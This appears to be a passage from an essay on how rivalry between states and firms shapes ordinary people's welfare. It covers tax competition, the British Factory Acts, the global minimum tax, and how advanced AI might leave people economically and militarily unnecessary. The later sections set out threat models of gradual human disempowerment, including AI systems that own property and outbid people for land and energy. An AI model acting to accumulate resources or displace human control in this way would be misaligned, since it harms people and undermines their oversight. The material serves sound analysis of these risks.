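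### What lasted after the mass army

Top tax rates fell furthest. The top US income tax rate fell from 91 per cent in 1963 to 28 per cent in 1988, and Britain cut its top rate on earnings from 83 to 40 per cent between 1979 and 1988. Scheve and Stasavage point out that opponents had been saying for more than a century that high taxes hurt growth, so that argument alone can't explain the cuts. In their view, the left lost its best argument for taxing the rich once people could no longer say that the rich owed something for a war they hadn't fought. They also found no link between controls on moving capital abroad and top personal income tax rates, which counts against globalisation as the explanation.

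Social spending, by contrast, has grown. It now averages about a fifth of GDP in the rich countries, more than twice its level in the early 1950s, although most of them stopped relying on mass conscription decades ago. Pensions and health care have millions of users who vote and would notice a cut, whereas few voters ever paid the top rate of tax. Mass schooling has also survived, because employers need people who can read even if armies need fewer of them. These gains have therefore had support from voters and employers for half a century, and their survival doesn't show that they would last if employers stopped needing people too, or if armies became largely automated.

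The age of large armies may not be over. Russia and Ukraine have each fielded hundreds of thousands of soldiers since 2022. Russia called up about 300,000 reservists in autumn 2022, and hundreds of thousands of other Russians left the country. Since then it has relied mainly on volunteers, many from poor regions, who receive signing bonuses that can exceed a year's wages. A government that can recruit soldiers by paying them individually has less need to offer the whole population anything in return.

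## Firms, mobile capital and the lowering of standards

Competition between manufacturers is more constant than war between great powers. A manufacturer that treats its workers better than its rivals do may have to charge more, and customers may not know or care why. Twenty-six pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Wedgwood, asked the British government in 1863 to restrict child labour in their own industry. They said that competition stopped any of them from cutting children's hours alone, and that they didn't expect a voluntary agreement to hold. Parliament extended the factory laws to potteries the following year.

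Suppose (the numbers are invented) that every pottery sells a crate of plates for 100 and spends 95 making it, and that shortening children's working hours would add 8 to the cost. A firm that shortened them alone would lose 3 on every crate at the old price. If the law required every firm to shorten them, the price could rise to about 108, and each firm would earn the same margin per crate on slightly lower sales.

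Better working conditions sometimes pay for themselves. Robert Owen cut the working day at his cotton mills in New Lanark to ten and three-quarter hours, stopped employing children under ten, and still made good profits. But some of his partners objected to the cost of his reforms, and most mill owners didn't follow him.

Governments can end up in the same position as the potteries. In a race to the bottom, countries or firms lower their standards or taxes in response to one another. The French statesman Jacques Necker described the idea as early as 1788, according to *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, 2022). Necker imagined a kingdom that abolished the weekly day of rest. It would gain an advantage over its neighbours until they did the same, and then everyone would be working on Sundays with no advantage to any kingdom.

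### How two governments can undercut each other

Tax competition works in a similar way. Imagine two countries that each have 100 units of capital, such as factories, and tax each unit at 4. If one country's tax is 1 lower than the other's, 40 units move there.

| | Tax in A and B | Capital in A and B | Revenue in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 and 4 | 100 and 100 | 400 and 400 |
| A cuts its tax | 3 and 4 | 140 and 60 | 420 and 240 |
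| B responds | 3 and 3 | 100 and 100 | 300 and 300 |

A gains 20 by cutting its tax. B then collects 300 if it matches the cut but only 240 if it keeps its old rate, so it does better to match. Both countries end up with no more capital than before and a quarter less revenue. Neither can recover the loss by itself, because a country that returned to a rate of 4 alone would collect only 240.

In this example, the tax stops falling before it reaches zero. If A cut its tax to 2 while B stayed at 3, A would collect only 280. With smaller cuts, the two countries would settle at 2.5.

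The standard model behind this argument comes from a 1986 article by the economists George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski. They imagined many identical local governments that share a fixed amount of capital and have to tax it to pay for public services. A town that wants a better school has to consider both the cost of the school and the investment that a higher tax would drive away. That investment would go to another town, so the country wouldn't lose it, but no town counts its neighbours' gain. All the towns therefore provide fewer public services than their residents would choose if the towns could set their taxes together.

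This conclusion assumes that governments spend the money well. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in *The Power to Tax* (1980) that governments tend to tax too much, so competition between them protects taxpayers. The model also treats the competitors as equals. A small country that cuts its tax rate loses little revenue on its own capital and can attract a great deal of foreign capital, so it may gain even after larger countries respond. Ireland, which taxed trading profits at 12.5 per cent from 2003 and attracted many American multinationals, benefited greatly from tax competition.

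The average corporate tax rate worldwide has fallen from around 40 per cent in 1980 to less than 25 per cent today. But revenue from these taxes has not fallen as a share of GDP in rich countries, partly because companies' profits grew and governments removed deductions. So there is good evidence that countries have competed to cut tax rates, but much less that this has left public services short of money.

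### Engels' pause

Early industrial Britain is the best-known case of workers falling behind while firms competed and machines improved. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) largely supports his account. The average worker in 1840 produced 46 per cent more than in 1780, but real wages were only 12 per cent higher. Over the next sixty years, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

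Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. Wages stagnated because the country did not yet have enough machinery for its workers. New machinery made investment more profitable, and the rate of profit roughly doubled, from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners invested part of their growing profits in more machinery. Once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages rose along with output.

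In this explanation, rivalry between firms matters only indirectly, by pushing mill owners to buy the new machines or be undersold. Rivalry between states may also have contributed. Other historians blame the pause partly on the wars with France, which raised food prices, and on the Corn Laws, which kept foreign grain expensive until 1846. Allen's model reproduces the pause without the wars or the Corn Laws, so he suspects that they were incidental.

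In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) argues that the pause was much smaller. Output per worker rose by 38 per cent between 1780 and 1840, according to newer figures. Estimates of real wage growth range from 12 to 47 per cent, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the highest ones.

Crafts also points out that workers and employers faced different prices. Workers spent most of their pay on food and rent, while the cloth their employers sold was rapidly getting cheaper. A wage that bought hardly any more bread could therefore take up the same share of what a mill earned. After allowing for this, Crafts finds that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, whereas in Allen's figures it fell to 44 per cent. Profits still grew as a share of income in Crafts's figures, but mainly at the expense of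 landowners.

Without the new industries, British workers would probably have been even poorer. The population was growing more than twice as fast as the old economy could have supported without a fall in wages. Crafts calculates that, judging by earlier experience, this growth should have cut real wages by about 25 per cent by 1820. Instead, they rose by about 12 per cent.

### Heights, hours and children

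Wages don't measure much of what factory work did to people. Hans-Joachim Voth estimated how long people worked from the testimony of court witnesses, who often mentioned what they had been doing at the time of a crime. He concluded that the working year lengthened by at least a fifth between 1760 and 1800. Some of the rise in yearly earnings therefore came from working longer.

Army records suggest that health got worse for a time. In *Height, Health and History* (1990), Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory found that average height fell among men born between about the 1820s and 1850s. Other researchers, using similar records, think the decline began decades earlier. They disagree partly because the army rejected men below a minimum height and sometimes changed that minimum. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimate that life expectancy at birth in the big industrial towns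 fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s.

Much of this harm came from crowded houses and dirty water, so the hours and wages employers set explain only part of it. Competition between employers explains child labour more directly, because children could be paid less and could tend many of the new machines. In *Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution* (2010), Jane Humphries studied more than 600 autobiographies by working men and found that boys' average age at starting work fell from about eleven and a half to about ten. Most of them worked on farms or in workshops, where competition was also strong but no factory law applied.

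### The Factory Acts

Parliament first limited children's hours in cotton mills in 1802 and 1819, but it left enforcement to local magistrates, who rarely did anything, so mills that obeyed the law had to compete with mills that ignored it. The Factory Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills and limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day. It also created paid inspectors, but only four for the whole country. An act of 1847 set a ten-hour limit for women and for everyone under eighteen. Mills could hardly run without these workers, so the act shortened the day for many men as well.

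Mill owners often said that shorter hours would lose them trade to foreign competitors, and ministers repeated the argument in Parliament in 1844. In a famous 1837 calculation, the economist Nassau Senior reckoned that a mill working eleven and a half hours a day earned its whole net profit in the last hour, so cutting that hour would wipe out the profit. He assumed that a mill working fewer hours would spend just as much on cotton and wages.

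Later events also count against the warning. British mills used over 50 percent more raw cotton in 1860 than in 1845. The industry might have grown faster without the acts, but foreign competition clearly didn't destroy it. Britain had more than half of the world's cotton spindles in this period, which gave it considerable room to absorb the costs of regulation. Its neighbours were also starting to regulate, Prussia in 1839 and France in 1841. In Prussia, a general had reported in 1828 that the factory districts could not supply their quota of fit recruits. Military rivalry therefore gave the Prussian state a reason to limit the harm to workers that commercial rivalry encouraged.

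Some mill owners wanted the acts. The elder Sir Robert Peel, who had made a fortune in cotton, introduced the laws of 1802 and 1819, and John Fielden, another cotton manufacturer, took the ten-hour bill through Parliament. Other supporters had more selfish motives. The economist Howard Marvel has argued that the 1833 act suited owners of large steam-powered mills because it hurt their smaller rivals, who relied on water power and needed long days to make up for time lost when rivers ran low.

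It is also uncertain how much the acts reduced child labour. The share of young children in cotton mills fell sharply after 1833, although parents and employers had reason to lie about ages and England had no general register of births until 1837. Clark Nardinelli argues that the decline had begun before the act, because parents were earning more and newer machines needed fewer children. The acts probably sped up a change that was already under way. In the potteries, children were still working long hours in 1863, and the firms said they needed a common rule.

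### Whether countries follow one another down

The modern version of the mill owners' argument is that countries weaken workers' rights to attract foreign investment. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, compared 135 countries over 17 years and found that when standards fell elsewhere, a country tended to lower its own. Countries weakened enforcement more than the laws themselves, and the pattern appeared mostly among developing countries whose standards were already weak.

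Davies and Vadlamannati's 2011 draft, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, covers 148 countries. Its index of labour standards counts 37 kinds of violation, such as banning unions or punishing strikers, but leaves out wages and safety. The draft compares each country's score in each year with the average score of all the others, giving larger economies more weight. If that average fell by one point, the country's own score fell by about 0.4. A typical fall elsewhere lowered a country's standards by about 4 per cent, and by about 5 per cent where they were already weak.

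A government that competes by not enforcing its labour laws can keep them in place to show foreign critics. In the 2011 figures, countries that had ratified the main international conventions on union rights had better laws than other countries but a worse record in practice. Some of the gap in practice could reflect better reporting, since workers who know their rights make more complaints.

The main result depends on how the estimates account for worldwide changes. It holds when they allow for a steady trend, but when Davies and Vadlamannati instead allowed for whatever affected all countries in a particular year, the relationship reversed, and standards appeared to rise where others' fell. They consider this an artefact, because the average for a country's rivals leaves out its own score, so within any year a country with high standards automatically has rivals with a lower average. This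 objection is fair, but if the estimates allow only for a steady trend, a shared shock, such as a debt crisis that leads several governments to repress unions at once, can look like countries copying each other.

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tested a narrower form of the claim. They asked whether a country's labour practices got worse after practices had worsened in countries whose firms export similar products, giving more weight to competitors that export a lot. Earlier studies had combined competitors' improvements with their deteriorations, although a race to the bottom concerns only deteriorations. Across most of the world's states and almost three decades, they found no sign of a race, even though labour rights deteriorated in many countries. They didn't test competition for investment, the kind Davies and Vadlamannati had in mind, so both findings could be true.

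Theory doesn't settle whether competition lowers labor standards. *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, by Im and McLaren, models production spread over several countries. In the model, opening up to the world makes a country richer, and richer countries choose stricter standards. When more countries join, standards may rise or fall, depending on whom a country is competing with. In an earlier version, Im and McLaren (2021) report that their preliminary data show no strong effect in either direction. A race to the bottom seems most likely in poor countries that enforce standards weakly and compete for the same factories, but the evidence for it is not strong.

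### Open economies with large governments

Rodrik (1998), in *Why do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?*, found that countries more exposed to the world economy tended to have bigger governments, whether they were rich or poor. If mobile capital prevented governments from taxing and spending, we would expect the opposite. Rodrik argued that trade exposes people to sudden changes in world prices, and public spending protects them. The relationship was strongest in countries where the prices of exports relative to imports were most unstable.

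Later studies have had mixed results. Farhad and Jetter (2019), in *On the Relationship between Trade Openness and Government Size*, studied 143 countries from the early 2000s to 2016 and found no general link between trade and government size, except in democracies with volatile export prices. The extra money went to areas such as housing and support for the economy, with no clear effect on health or education. They found nothing similar in autocracies. This resembles the pattern in wartime taxation, where outside pressure helped ordinary people mainly when they could vote.

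Trade also differs from capital mobility, because a country can export a lot while its factories stay where they are. Rodrik's finding is therefore weaker evidence about tax competition than about globalisation in general.

### How standards spread upward

Competition can also raise standards. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state whose rules on car exhaust spread elsewhere. Carmakers could not afford to lose such a large market, so they built cleaner cars for it. Once they had paid to develop these cars, they had less reason to resist similar rules elsewhere, and some had reason to welcome rules that would burden less advanced competitors. Congress later tightened the national standards to match California's, and German firms that already exported clean cars to America supported stricter European limits.

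Later work supports him on cars. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* finds that developing countries that export cars and parts to places with strict emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, studied American states' spending on pollution control in general between 1977 and 1994 and found that California played at best a minor role.

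The difference is probably because California's exhaust rules apply to every car sold there, wherever it is made. A rule about a factory's smoke or its workers' hours applies only to factories inside the border, so a manufacturer can escape it by moving and still sell to the same customers. Most labour standards regulate how goods are made rather than the goods themselves, so a large market doesn't automatically spread them.

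Governments can extend their labour rules abroad by refusing to import goods made in ways they forbid. The United States has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, but until 2016 it exempted goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity. Inspectors also find it much harder to learn who picked the cotton in a shirt than to test a car's exhaust.

### The International Labour Organization

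The victors of the First World War tried to set common rules for labour through the Treaty of Versailles of 1919. It created the International Labour Organization (ILO), where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour conventions. The victors justified common rules in the treaty by describing a nation's failure to adopt humane conditions as "an obstacle in the way of other nations which desire to improve the conditions" of their own workers. Fear of revolution was another motive, since the Bolsheviks had taken power in Russia only eighteen months earlier.

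The ILO's first convention, agreed in Washington later that year, limited industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 a week, with longer hours allowed in Japan and India. But conventions bind only the countries that ratify them. Britain never ratified this one, and France and Italy ratified it only on condition that their main competitors did too. The ILO was meant to stop governments from waiting for one another in this way. The convention's failure did less harm than it might have, because several European countries had already passed eight-hour laws under pressure from their own workers.

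The ILO publishes reports on violations and gives technical help, but it has very little power to punish. A government that ratifies a convention but fails to enforce it usually faces only criticism. In 2000 the ILO asked its members to review their dealings with Myanmar because of forced labour there, the first time it had made such a request about any country.

### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of multinational groups with yearly revenues of at least €750 million. The agreement deals with holdouts much better than the ILO's conventions do.

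Suppose a group books a profit of 1,000 in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. It pays 50 there, which is 100 less than the 15 per cent minimum requires. The low-tax country can collect the missing 100 itself. If it doesn't, the country where the group has its headquarters can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can. The group pays 150 in any case, so the low-tax country gives up revenue by staying out and attracts no profits in return.

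As one would expect, low-tax countries are adopting the minimum tax themselves. Khaleej Times' *Saudi Arabia to impose 15% minimum top-up tax on multinational companies* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia will start collecting it in January 2027. Ireland, for years one of the main beneficiaries of low rates, expects its 15 per cent rate to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). By January 2026, more than 65 countries had begun to implement the global minimum tax agreement (CBA Newsroom's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026)).

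The United States was powerful enough to avoid being bound by the global minimum tax. Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax*, an article for tax lawyers, describes how it obtained an exemption. The Trump administration withdrew from the minimum tax project in January 2025, objecting most to the provision that lets other countries tax profits earned in America. Congress then drafted an extra tax on payments to people and firms from countries that used that provision. In June 2025 the other G7 countries agreed in principle to exempt American multinationals, and Congress dropped the proposed tax.

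In January 2026, more than 145 countries agreed to exempt groups with American headquarters from the two charges that let foreign governments tax profits outside their own borders. The exemption applies in each country once that country has written it into law. American companies still pay American minimum taxes (ABA Banking Journal, *Treasury announces U.S. exemption from global minimum business tax*, 2026), as well as the top-up taxes that countries such as Ireland charge on profits booked there. In return, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*, other countries secured a renewed commitment that those local taxes come first.

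Many of the countries involved worried that the exemption would put their own firms at a disadvantage. So far only the United States qualifies, though others can apply. Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* raises the possibility that some multinationals will move their headquarters to America to benefit, or that governments will redesign their tax systems to resemble the American one. Either response would renew the tax competition that the global minimum tax was meant to reduce.

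The minimum tax still leaves governments other ways to compete, much as the 1963 test ban still allowed underground nuclear tests. It exempts some profit in proportion to a group's payroll, buildings and machinery in a country, and the 2026 changes make more room for tax breaks tied to real spending, such as research. A government can therefore still use tax breaks to bid for a factory or a laboratory, as long as the company builds it. This competition brings jobs, unlike moving profits on paper, but it still costs participating governments some of the revenue they could have spent on their people.

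## What happens if AI makes people less useful to states and firms

Governments compete for factories partly because factory workers earn wages and pay taxes. A factory with almost no workers generates much less in wages and workers' taxes, although it still adds to national output and can still make weapons. If advanced AI did most of the work, an entire country could likewise produce goods and weapons while its people earned much less in wages and paid much less in tax.

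Several writers have warned about what might follow. Put together, their argument has four steps:

1. AI does the work of employees, soldiers and officials more cheaply than people can.
2. A government's revenue and military strength stop depending on most of its citizens.
3. Rulers gain less by investing in people and lose less by ignoring them.
4. States that keep investing in people fall behind rivals that don't.

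In the welfare-share formula, AI would lower *a*, which stands for how much people's condition matters to power.

The argument could fail at its first step, because AI may not make people less useful. Machines replaced hand-weavers two centuries ago, but industry later needed more workers than ever. In economists' models, wages can keep rising while plenty of work remains too complex for machines, but they may collapse once machines can do all of it. Between these extremes, a country might automate its farms and offices but still need nurses and electricians, who could bargain for a great deal while most other people could bargain for very little.

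### Elites, incentives and institutions

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel started from Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that industrial elites gave up power because they had less to fear from democracy than landowners did, and more to fear from refusing it. Poor voters can divide up an estate and farm it themselves, but a car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. The owner also gains from some of what voters want, such as public schools. Refusing democracy became riskier because industrial workers live close together and can strike, and conscripts can refuse to fight.

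Garfinkel argued that widespread automation would reverse both changes. Strikes and draft refusal would achieve nothing, and machines could put down protests. Many people might live on welfare payments and vote for heavy redistribution, while elites would gain nothing from an educated population. He also pointed out that dictatorship has been the normal form of government for nearly all of the five thousand years since states appeared. He would therefore bet against democracy lasting, though he thought nobody could be confident about it.

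Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the argument to firms in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They think states and large companies look after people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. AI that replaces workers would remove the financial reason. They argue that a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has no financial reason to fund schools, so teaching jobs may not be safe even if, as is often argued, parents will always want human teachers.

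They also suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes, which was 11.5 per cent in the average rich country in 2022. If that share rose towards the share that oil provides in oil-producing states, it would be a sign that governments were coming to depend more on AI companies than on their citizens.

Neglect could also make people less useful than they would otherwise be. Carvalho (2025) suggests in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that people who have to compete with AI may invest less in learning and have fewer skilled people to learn from. Their abilities would then decline while AI improved. Carvalho presents this as part of an unlikely but catastrophic scenario in which elites also dismantle public education, because a country's output and military power no longer depend on its population.

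Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments, markets and culture serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they do the work that keeps these systems running. Officials can refuse cruel orders, and staff can leave a company they despise. Both kinds of influence would weaken as AI took over the work, even if no single system suddenly became more capable or seized power. Losing influence in one area could also weaken it in others, for instance if firms used money earned from AI to influence laws and public opinion.

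Garfinkel expects elites to benefit from this change. Drago and Laine expect people to remain in charge of the most powerful organisations, at least for a while. Kulveit argues that even those people could lose control, because competition would push them to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems that decide faster.

### When machines bid for land and energy

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz describe how people could lose out even without a hostile government. Machines that do the same work as people add to the supply of labour, which lowers wages. Wages may recover if the economy can build more of everything else that workers need, such as factories and tools. But the supply of land is fixed, so landowners gain as the growing number of machines increases demand for it.

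In the invented example below, land stands for everything that people can't produce more of. Output is the square root of the product of the number of workers and the amount of land, which is fixed at 100 units. Half of output goes to landowners and half to workers, whether human or machine.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 100 | 100 |
| Machine workers | 0 | 9,900 |
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
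| Income of landowners | 50 | 500 |
| Income of machine owners | 0 | 495 |
| Total human wages | 50 | 5 |

Output and land rents rise tenfold, but human wages fall by 90%. A 10% tax on landowners' income would raise 50, more than the 45 that workers lost. Korinek and Stiglitz emphasise that such a tax would do little economic damage, because it would not change the amount of land.

In Korinek and Stiglitz's most extreme scenario, AI systems own property and act for themselves. They multiply much faster than people do and bid up the price of energy and land until many people can't afford to raise children. The human population then shrinks, even if no one starves. This resembles the spread of farming, when larger groups took over land that foragers needed, except that the larger group would be AI systems. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest forbidding people to sell their land and energy rights to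 AI systems, or giving everyone an income that rises with the prices of what they need.

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, makes part of this argument. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any job a person can. When only people worked, wages couldn't stay below what a person needs to survive, because workers would die and labour would become scarce. If machines can do the same work, wages could fall to the cost of running a machine, which might be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

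Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if AI is better at every task, both sides gain when people do the tasks where they are least far behind. Epoch AI's essay accepts this principle but points out that it guarantees only that people can find work, not that the work will pay enough to live on. Its author guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a two-in-three chance by 2125, but expects faster innovation to support wages for a while, possibly for many years. Epoch AI notes that people could still live well on other income even if wages fell that low.

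These versions differ most in how much they depend on rivalry. Garfinkel describes a struggle between elites and everyone else that could take place in a country with no foreign enemies. For Korinek and Stiglitz, the pressure comes from markets. Drago and Laine mention competition between states only briefly, when they warn that a state paying everyone a basic income could fall behind. Only Kulveit and colleagues make competition central to their argument. An agreement between states might therefore slow the process they describe, but it would do little about the struggle Garfinkel describes.

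### Automated armies

Railways and mass conscription gave ordinary men some power over their governments, and automated weapons could take it away. Von Knebel, who reviewed research on why democracy rose and lasted, notes that most European laws giving everyone the vote were passed around the time of major wars. Rulers with automated armies would have less reason to offer political rights.

Private gun ownership matters less. Von Knebel finds little correlation between a heavily armed population and democracy. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet the rebels who overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 needed help from NATO aircraft. If private guns have rarely restrained governments with modern weapons, automated armies won't reduce that restraint much.

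It would be worse to lose soldiers who can refuse orders. In August 1991, members of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed within days. Machines might carry out such an order at once. Von Knebel also expects AI to help dictators guard against coups and get good information, both long-standing problems for them. But a dictator would still have to trust whoever controlled the machines' software, and a handful of engineers might find it easier to seize power than a general who has to persuade thousands of soldiers.

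Automated armies are still some way from replacing soldiers. Russia and Ukraine have used drones on an enormous scale, but both still need very large armies. Von Knebel ranks automated armies and cheaper repression as lesser threats to democracy than the automation of work and rising inequality. That ranking seems right, since many democracies have kept their elections for decades without conscription, but no democracy has yet existed without needing most of its workers.

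### Why each firm may automate too much

The workers one firm replaces are often other firms' customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this could lead firms to replace more workers than is good for the firms themselves.

In this illustrative example, a worker earns 100 and AI costs 30 to do the same job, so a firm saves 70 on each job it automates. The displaced worker recovers 30 through a new job or benefits, so their income falls by 70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. If the industry has seven equal firms, the one that cut the job loses only 5 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other 30.

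In this example, the extra cost of fitting AI into a job rises steadily from 0 for the easiest job to automate to 100 for the hardest. Before that cost, a firm saves 70 by automating one more job and loses 5 in sales, a gain of 65. It therefore keeps automating until the extra cost reaches 65, when it has replaced 65 per cent of its workers. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full 35 that they lose in sales between them. The gain would then be only 35, and they would stop at 35 per cent.

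The following table gives a firm's change in profit per job, compared with no automation anywhere.

| | Rivals replace 35% of workers | Rivals replace 65% of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Firm replaces 35% | +6.1 | −2.9 |
| Firm replaces 65% | +10.6 | +1.6 |

Each firm earns more by replacing 65 per cent, whatever its rivals do. All seven firms do this and gain 1.6 each, although they could have gained 6.1 each. Workers lose 45.5 per cent of their income instead of 24.5 per cent. Pottery manufacturers in Staffordshire faced a similar problem over child labour, and they also doubted that a voluntary agreement would hold.

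The gap grows with the number of competitors, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist would not automate too much by this standard, since it would bear the whole loss. Better AI makes the problem worse. If machines also produce more than the people they replace, each firm hopes to take customers from the others by automating, but those gains cancel out when every firm automates.

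Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas used the model to compare several remedies.

| Remedy | Effect on how much firms automate |
|---|---|
| Universal basic income | None, though people live better |
| Tax on profits | None, since the most profitable choice stays the same |
| Agreement among some of the firms | Reduces the excess, but each member gains by breaking it |
| Giving workers a share of profits | Reduces the excess |
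| Retraining for better-paid jobs | Reduces the excess, and removes it if workers recover their full wage |
| Tax on each automated job | Removes the excess |

In the example, the right tax on each automated job is 30, which equals the loss that a firm imposes on its rivals by automating it. A firm's gain from automating one more job then falls from 65 to 35, so it stops automating at 35 per cent. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, and the tax could fall as more people found good jobs. If retrained workers ended up earning more than before, firms would automate too little and the government should subsidise automation instead.

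The result for universal basic income is narrow. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model an equal payment to everyone, with or without a job, and say they are not judging every possible design. They also judge each remedy only by whether it corrects the amount of automation. A payment that keeps people fed is valuable even if firms keep replacing workers at the same rate.

The model covers one industry in one period, with identical firms whose owners initially spend nothing on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider such simplifications conservative, but at least one, counting money rather than goods, may exaggerate the problem. Firms produce as much as before, so when customers have less to spend, prices fall and anyone who still has money can buy more with it. Part of what firms lose therefore goes to their remaining customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a similar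 gain when AI raises output, but not in their main result.

Researchers can test the model by looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competing firms. Cheaper production should normally raise profits, so this pattern would be hard to explain in other ways. In March 2026, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas thought that AI had not yet displaced enough workers for it to appear.

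Their remedy, a tax on automation, could also drive automation abroad if only one country adopted it. They therefore suggest that governments act together or charge a matching tax on imports. Without either measure, states could compete to attract automation by keeping the tax low.

### What happened to people in oil states

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources, such as oil, that don't depend on its citizens' work. Rentier states are the closest existing parallel to a government funded by AI, and their record is very mixed.

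Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil. According to Drago and Laine, its investment fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and its people are among the healthiest and best educated in the world. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while countries that were already fairly democratic did not. But Norway is a weak test of the argument about AI, because most of its revenue comes from other sources and most Norwegian adults work and pay taxes.

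Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a better comparison. Between 1995 and 2014, each earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Both were very poor when long-ruling autocrats took power in the 1970s or shortly before.

| Child deaths per 1,000 births | 1971 | 2010 | Regional average in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 | 32 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 | 89 |

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose figures Drago and Laine quote, attribute the difference to what rulers feared. Oil lets a small group around the ruler keep most of the money, unless a serious threat of revolt makes it safer to share. Until the mid-1970s, Oman fought Marxist rebels in its south who had the support of neighbouring South Yemen. The revolt gave Oman's sultan a reason to build clinics and schools that was unrelated to any need for workers, much as the Russian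 Revolution gave European governments a reason to offer reforms.

Drago and Laine doubt that people could still win concessions by threatening revolt. A government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could find most plots early and defeat an uprising without depending on its soldiers' loyalty. It might also take back its concessions once the danger had passed. This is plausible, though Oman's welfare programmes have continued for half a century since the rebellion ended.

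*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) goes much further, claiming that most citizens of oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but it gives no poverty figures. The claim is almost certainly wrong for Oman and Saudi Arabia. People in both countries live to nearly 80 on average, and Oman's child death rate in 2010 was less than a third of the regional average. Oil provides about 75 per cent of Saudi state revenue, and the state has used much of it to pay for public jobs, free health care and subsidies. Some Saudis are poor, but the government publishes little about how many.

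The claim comes closer to the truth for Venezuela, where a university survey in 2021 classed about three-quarters of the population as extremely poor by income. However, poverty had fallen sharply in the 2000s, when oil prices were high and the government was spending heavily on its supporters. Most Venezuelans became destitute after the oil income collapsed, through years of mismanagement, a fall in prices and later American sanctions. This happened because the state had failed to develop any other source of income, rather than because oil wealth had freed it from needing its people. More than seven million people left. Venezuela also held competitive elections for forty years while living on oil, so early democracy does not always protect people as it did in Norway.

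Being useful protects people only if they are also hard to replace or have some other power. Migrant workers in the Gulf states are an example. About four in ten residents of Saudi Arabia are foreigners, and they do most of the work in private firms. For decades, their right to stay depended on a single employer, who could often stop them from changing jobs or leaving the country. They had far fewer rights than citizens, whose labour the state needed less. Employers could replace one migrant with another, and migrants had no political claim on the government.

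Evidence from oil states also can't test the last step of the argument, that rivals overtake a state that keeps looking after its people. The Gulf monarchies have long relied on American protection, which gives them slack that a great power in a close contest would not have. The evidence can show that a government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still treat them well, and that its wealth alone won't make it do so.

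### Whether abundance would make welfare cheap

AI that made people unnecessary would probably also make countries much richer. Suppose output is 100 and keeping everyone healthy and comfortable costs 30. If output rises to 1,000 and the cost stays the same, the share of output needed falls from 30 per cent to 3 per cent. The welfare-share formula implies that a state would then lose only 3 per cent of its power by looking after people, even if *a* dropped to zero, meaning that looking after them added nothing to power. A government that cared only a little about its people could therefore still keep them comfortable.

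This seems to me the strongest objection to the argument, but it depends on prices. Suppose that 10 of the 30 pays for the land and energy used for housing, food and heating. If land and energy became ten times as expensive, as land did in the earlier example, the cost of looking after everyone would rise to 120, or 12 per cent of output. It would return to 30 per cent if they became 28 times as expensive.

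Small differences in spending can also add up when economies grow fast. Imagine that a state that reinvests all its output grows by 30 per cent a year, and that spending on people reduces growth in proportion. A rival that spends 3 per cent of its output on people grows by 29.1 per cent. After twenty years, the state that spends nothing on people has an economy 15 per cent larger. States have survived bigger disadvantages. But if the rival has to spend 12 per cent, the first state's economy ends up 75 per cent larger, and the rival might well feel forced to cut back. So competition could still matter after AI makes a country rich, if land or energy is scarce.

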